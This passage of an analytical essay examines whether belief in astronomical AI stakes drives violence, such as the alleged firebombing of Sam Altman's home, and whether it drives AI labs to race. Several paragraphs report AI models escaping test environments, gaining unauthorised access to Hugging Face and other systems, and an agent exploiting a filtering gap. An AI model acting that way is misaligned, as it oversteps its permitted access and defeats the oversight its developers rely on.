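Dated messages could show whether the argument for violence came before the pressure, and interviews could show how long former members kept their beliefs. The evidence so far is mixed. The Zizians' long attachment to their theory and Snyder's apparent distance from the group support Brennan's account. Leverage seems to fit Habryka's account better, because the abuse there did not come from one person. Trainers who broke other people down in six-hour sessions were having panic attacks themselves.

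Astronomical stakes are a contributing cause in both accounts. In Brennan's, they make other bad ideas more dangerous, and in Habryka's, they supply the standard that members compete to meet. Unlike most standards, this one can never be met, so the competition in devotion has no natural end. A food bank volunteer can finish her shift and go home satisfied, but someone trying to save everyone who might ever live can always do more.

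### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges.

In a sworn federal *Criminal Complaint* (2026), the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos alleges that Moreno-Gama threw the device at about 3:37 a.m. and, less than an hour and a half later, hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to the complaint, police found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document in three parts. One part listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, another discussed "our impending extinction", and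 the last was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The writer said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".

The state charges include two counts of attempted murder. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that he brought a knife, a gun and ammunition from Texas. The federal charges carry five to 20 years in prison for the attempted arson and up to ten for the unregistered weapon. Prosecutors may also treat the case as domestic terrorism if they find he meant to change public policy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

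Moreno-Gama had been writing about extinction for months. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes his essay "A Eulogy for Man", one of six long posts he published between January and March. In it he argues that more advanced civilisations have usually conquered less advanced ones, and that "a few insecure men at the top" have decided to build a more advanced one anyway. He also praises a figure called the Warrior, who is willing to die and kill for his ideas. In December 2025 he had posted "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

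The passages that The Decoder quotes are about a threat to people now alive and the men the writer blames for it. None of them counts future generations or multiplies a payoff by a probability. They are closer to the thinking behind ordinary political violence than to an astronomical-stakes argument, and they fit the finding that past mass killers usually had hated enemies as well as a great cause.

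His lawyers blame mental illness. Within days of the attack, they said he had been in an acute crisis and called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). At a bail hearing in May, his public defender, Diamond Ward, said the suspect had been seeing a psychiatrist since February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor answered that the suspect had spent weeks planning the attack, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*).

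The case had progressed little by July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, meaning treatment in place of prosecution, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

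Illness and belief could both have played a part. Delusions often draw on things the person already worries about, and the attacker had joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack, long before he began seeing the psychiatrist. Nobody has said publicly when the illness began. Without his fear of AI, he might have harmed no one or chosen a different target.

Whether he acted alone is also uncertain. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. If he had no accomplice, Habryka's theory explains little about this case, since he had no group to impress.

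### His link to PauseAI, and the Kirchner alarm

After the attack, some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist, but according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted only 34 messages in about two years, held no role and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a separate group that uses civil disobedience, and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting there when someone told him it would, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

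An earlier scare involved Sam Kirchner, then 27, a much more central figure in the movement who co-founded Stop AI in 2024 with Guido Reichstadter. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she had expelled both men because they wanted to break the law. In November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and murder people, and the company told staff to shelter in place. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. A fellow campaigner phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and there is no public evidence that he attacked anyone at OpenAI.

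Kirchner's path supports part of Habryka's theory, because he moved from a moderate group to a more radical one that the moderates had no part in. But Stop AI did not follow him to violence. Its members kept their rule and removed him, which protected the group but left nobody to restrain him. PauseAI similarly argued in a statement defending itself that frightened people will look for some way to act, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with no one urging restraint. That is plausible, but PauseAI has an obvious interest in believing it, and nobody has tested whether joining such a group makes violence less likely.

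### Who is to blame?

Campaigners condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), PauseAI's largest single funder. He called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Altman wrote that fear about AI is justified and that he had underestimated the power of words. He suggested that a critical magazine profile of him had made things more dangerous, though he later withdrew his description of it as "incendiary". He asked everyone to tone down the rhetoric so that there would be "fewer explosions in fewer homes".

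Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring the violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the campaign groups, told Goldman that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can be radicalised by talk of extinction even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can lead to violence, as he thinks it did with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century.

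The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, takes a position between these in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He asks campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop describing attacks as the inevitable result of the companies' conduct. He still accepts statements about cause and effect, including the claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. This is a sensible rule, since a warning about a technology doesn't direct hatred at anyone. But it can't remove the risk that Weiss-Blatt describes, because listeners can work out who is building the technology.

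Ending all talk of extinction would be reasonable only if the danger were imaginary, and Weiss-Blatt's point doesn't bear on whether it is. A warning about a deadly virus may also frighten an unstable person into attacking a laboratory, but most people would still want public health officials to give it.

### How rare is this?

Nobody has counted the people who strongly expect AI to cause extinction, so any rate of violence among them is a rough guess. At the time of the attack on Altman's home, campaigners knew of no earlier attack in the name of AI safety. The table assumes one such attack in the three years after PauseAI's founding in May 2023. One attack is weak evidence of the underlying rate, so the last column gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing only one.

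| People who strongly expect extinction from AI | Attacks per 100,000 people a year | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The United States has about five homicides a year for every 100,000 people. If at least 100,000 people hold the belief, they have committed this kind of attack far less often than Americans commit homicide. However, most homicides grow out of quarrels and robberies, and political attacks on public figures are much rarer. If 34 Americans a year carried out such an attack, the normal rate would be about 0.01 per 100,000, and the rate in the middle row would be 33 times that. So the belief could multiply a person's chance of committing this kind of violence and still leave it at around one in 300,000 a year. But there is only one case, and the accused man may have been psychotic, so chance is an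 equally good explanation.

The Zizians add more to the count. If the rationalist community has had about 10,000 members, six deaths in ten years is a rate of six per 100,000 a year, roughly the national homicide rate. A community with many well-paid programmers should have a much lower rate. But all six deaths involve this one small group, so they are something like one unlucky event, and the belief that mattered most in the group was its decision theory.

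The belief that the world will end soon is far more common than any row of the table suggests. About one in three Americans in Billet's survey held it, and very few people who hold it attack anyone. Mowshowitz predicts that most violence over AI in the next several years will come from people angry about matters such as lost jobs rather than about extinction.

### Why campaigners say violence would backfire

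Critics of the movement often argue that sincere believers would be violent. Mowshowitz collects examples, including taunts that anyone who really expected AI to kill their children would bomb a data centre, and that those who won't are cowards or frauds. In the document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama, the writer makes the same inference and offers violence as proof that he is sincere.

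The inference from high stakes to violence fails because it leaves out whether violence would work. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares wrote, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, so if someone burned down one company's office, the others would continue and the damaged company would rebuild. The attack would also lead people to associate warnings about AI with terrorism, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and make it harder for rival companies and countries to trust one another.

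Yudkowsky's alternative is an international treaty. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes a draft from his institute that would confine the specialised chips used to train and run large AI systems to a limited number of data centres and allow them to operate only under international supervision. He acknowledges that states would have to use force to uphold it. But under a law, people know in advance what will lead to force against them and can avoid it, whereas nobody can predict or negotiate with a man carrying a firebomb.

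An illustration with invented numbers shows how the trade-off works. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%, a treaty would halve it, and the treaty has a 10% chance of happening:

0.10 × 10 percentage points = 1 percentage point

Now suppose an attack frightens enough politicians away from the cause to lower the treaty's chance to 9%. The expected benefit falls to 0.9 points, so the attack has raised the risk by 0.1 points. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million deaths in expectation. To make up for this, the attack would have to cut the risk by 0.1 points in some other way, and delaying one company by a few weeks is very unlikely to do that. As in the example of mistaken killings, counting future generations doesn't change the result.

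The evidence that violence generally fails is open to dispute. Members of Stop AI liked to cite research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, but the campaigns they studied sought independence or a change of regime, not a law about a technology. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suspected publication bias, reasoning that few scholars want to write a paper showing that violent protest works. The main argument against attacking AI companies doesn't depend on this research. There are many companies, so stopping only one achieves little.

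This calculation does least to restrain desperate people, who are the most likely to consider violence. Someone who gives the treaty a 10% chance has a lot to lose by discrediting it, but someone who gives it one chance in 10,000 has almost nothing to lose, and a few weeks' delay may begin to look worthwhile. Desperate people therefore need the calculation less than they need Mowshowitz's rule that attacks would be wrong even if they were effective.

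## Do AI companies take greater risks because they believe the stakes are enormous?

Campaigners who fear extinction from AI can protest, donate or lobby. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had similar fears and decided to build the technology themselves. If such fears lead people to take bad risks, that would matter most at leading AI companies, whose mistakes could harm people everywhere.

### The argument in the founders' words

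On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes the next lines, where Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn what they might at a startup. In a blog post that year, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

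OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AI affects society. It also feared a race in the late stages of development that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

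Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before they left. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company works on the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and proving that large models are dangerous requires large models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. They add that commercial success is central to the mission because it pays for research and brings influence over policy and industry norms.

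The argument can rest on a threat to everyone now alive, without counting 10²⁴ future lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives as much weight to the diseases AI might cure as to that threat. But it resembles an astronomical-stakes argument, because a company treats a modest change in the odds of an enormous outcome as a reason to do something it considers dangerous.

### What has to be true

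The argument has three premises: that powerful AI will arrive whether or not this company builds it, that the company is more careful than whoever would otherwise lead, and that joining the race doesn't speed it up enough to cancel the benefit.

Whether a careful newcomer lowers the risk of catastrophe by entering the race depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if the newcomer does, and that the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of taking the lead. Entering cuts the risk to 17.5%, but the extra competition leaves every company less time for safety, which raises the risk again. If that increase is more than 2.5 percentage points, entering makes catastrophe more likely overall.

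| Assumptions | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer halves the risk if it leads; competition adds 1 point | 20% | 18.5% |
| The same, but competition adds 4 points | 20% | 21.5% |
| Newcomer's risk is 18%, not 10%; competition adds 1 point | 20% | 20.5% |
| As in the first row, but with a 10% chance that nobody would have built it otherwise | 18% | 18.5% |

The newcomer should enter only in the first row. As with the argument for attacking AI companies, counting future generations changes none of the answers, so the size of the stakes can't justify entering unless the premises hold.

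The founders of a new AI company are usually the ones who judge whether it is careful. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI, and Musk later started his own rival, xAI. At most one company can be the most careful, but every company that believes it is has a reason to compete. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, since each confident group of founders can add another competitor on its own.

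### Was it coming anyway?

We can't know how AI would have developed over the past decade without OpenAI. Google was already investing heavily, and companies in the United States and China now build advanced models, so Altman was probably right that somebody would develop AI. But he asked whether anyone could stop it altogether. Critics of the argument would be right if the world could have delayed AI for some years and used the time well.

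In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says he now believes that slowing AI development to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that today's models are far more informative. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

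Other insiders have asked for a way to slow down. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that might all prefer to slow down together but can't risk doing it alone.

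In September, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". That supports the claim that AI is coming regardless, but AI companies have helped to make it true. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, which the governor vetoed, and to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but the lobbying is a matter of record. A company that helps to defeat rules is in a weak position to cite their absence as a reason to race.

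### Are they more careful?

In principle, this premise is the easiest to check, because outsiders could compare companies' safeguards, accidents and audits. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's staff accidentally left its models connected to the internet during tests, and those models also gained unauthorised access to systems. Amodei calls the OpenAI case more severe but thinks every company should act as if it had happened at their own.

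Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. This reversed the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic may have had better safeguards than OpenAI, or it may have trusted its safeguards too much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, an outside testing organisation, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason for a company that doesn't want to speed up the race, but it means the public has to take the evidence on trust.

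Amodei's remedy is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervision works because the law requires it. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will end up applying for jobs at the company, and he compares the arrangement with Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron.

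### Did they speed things up?

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. By April 2026 it was reporting annualised revenue of $30 billion, ahead of the $25 billion OpenAI had last reported. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said accounting choices inflated Anthropic's figure by $8 billion. By September, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race.

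In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices because they help to win staff and customers. His main evidence is from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He argues that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

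Companies also show some signs of copying each other in public, and Anthropic is not the only one being copied. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of his company's pretraining loss and suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure. Pretraining loss measures how well models predict text before their later training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own chart, a kind of data that companies rarely share.

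In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic makes a bad bargain by racing towards superintelligence to gain influence over safety. Its rivals respond by joining both that race and the race to the top on safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can start a race to the top from second place. If so, the argument for being at the frontier doesn't justify being in front.

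This premise has held up worst of the three. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, so more companies are developing frontier AI than there would otherwise have been.

### A conclusion that pays

If the argument is right, careful people should do something that will also make them rich and powerful. That is a reason to check it more strictly than an argument for giving up their salaries, though it doesn't make the argument false. Sincerely wanting the right answer offers little protection, since the students in Nairobi made errors even when a month's income depended on their answers.

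OpenAI's founders worried early about incentives and control. In November 2015, Musk complained to Altman that a proposed mixture of nonprofit salaries and startup stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", in an email that OpenAI later published. In 2017, two other co-founders told Musk that his preferred structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI later adopted safeguards against its own incentives. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to keep the company from chasing profit at the risk of catastrophe, and a promise to help a rival.

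These safeguards have not lasted well. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles, published in April, leave out the promise to stop competing, although the Charter stayed on the company's website.

OpenAI's promise to help a rival was the best test of whether it cared more about a safe outcome than about being the one to deliver it. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for dropping the promise, since joining forces with one rival would concentrate power, and Altman wrote that month that nobody should hold the "ring". But the most obvious rival to help was Anthropic, its closest commercial competitor, and keeping the promise would have become very expensive.

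Anthropic has been more candid than most about its reservations. In 2023 it acknowledged that its work on AI might bias its view of how fast the technology would advance. It also warned that a world where safety is unsolvable might look safe until very powerful systems exist. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. By its own account, though, the evidence might come suddenly and be hard to spot, and the people looking for it would have much to lose by finding it.

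### Restraint, and what else could explain it

The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that both companies have held back when it cost them money. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale and instead gave access to firms such as Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so that they could find flaws in their own products before attackers did (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, judged the restriction necessary in a post that week.

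Other motives would have led Anthropic to the same decision. Calling a product too powerful to sell is very good advertising, and the partners were also valuable customers. Dresser, speaking as a competitor, claimed that Anthropic hadn't bought enough computing power. If she was right, it would have struggled to serve everyone anyway. Any software company would also fear lawsuits if criminals used its product to break into hospitals, whatever it thought about extinction. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public that month, with added safeguards, so the restriction delayed general sales by about two months.

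OpenAI's pauses were more disruptive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some of OpenAI's training after the Hugging Face break-in. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold, and the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. On 20 September, an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The halt ended on 1 October.

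The timing suggests that OpenAI had other reasons to pause too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the wider halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, while lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike scandals. Several senior safety staff had left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Pausing after finding a fault also doesn't require a belief in enormous stakes, since airlines ground their planes for the same reason.

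Still, OpenAI did stop on its own, which counts against the claim that no company can. But it stopped for only a few days, which doesn't show that a company could stop for a year while its rivals kept going.

An older, less famous case may be better evidence of sincere restraint. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. No accident or politician had forced this decision, and OpenAI took the market after releasing ChatGPT that November. Anthropic was then a small company and may not have known what a chatbot would be worth, but the decision fits its stated beliefs better than it fits a desire for profit.

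### Too little alarm, or too much?

Critics who want AI development to stop don't think a developer's care makes enough difference. If superhuman AI would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, as Soares and Yudkowsky argue, then a careful company is only slightly safer than a careless one, as in the third row of the table, and another competitor only brings the danger closer. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small. The whole case for Anthropic depends on this belief, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

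Other critics think the talk of danger is a sales pitch. Dresser told OpenAI's staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. But Altman had been giving similar warnings for a decade, starting before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI to sell, so it is unlikely that he invented them as marketing. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that some of the dangers are real. Sincere warnings can still help a business, though, and a company that honestly fears the technology can exaggerate what a particular model can do.

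Karpf's version is harder to dismiss because he grants that Amodei means what he says. Karpf argues that Amodei sets his concern aside whenever it conflicts with commercial ambition. Anthropic was preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay". Karpf adds that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for companies to gain time without losing commercial advantage. Amodei has since asked for binding legislation, and he wants states to be able to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm. Those positions are harder to explain if Anthropic only wanted to protect its lead.
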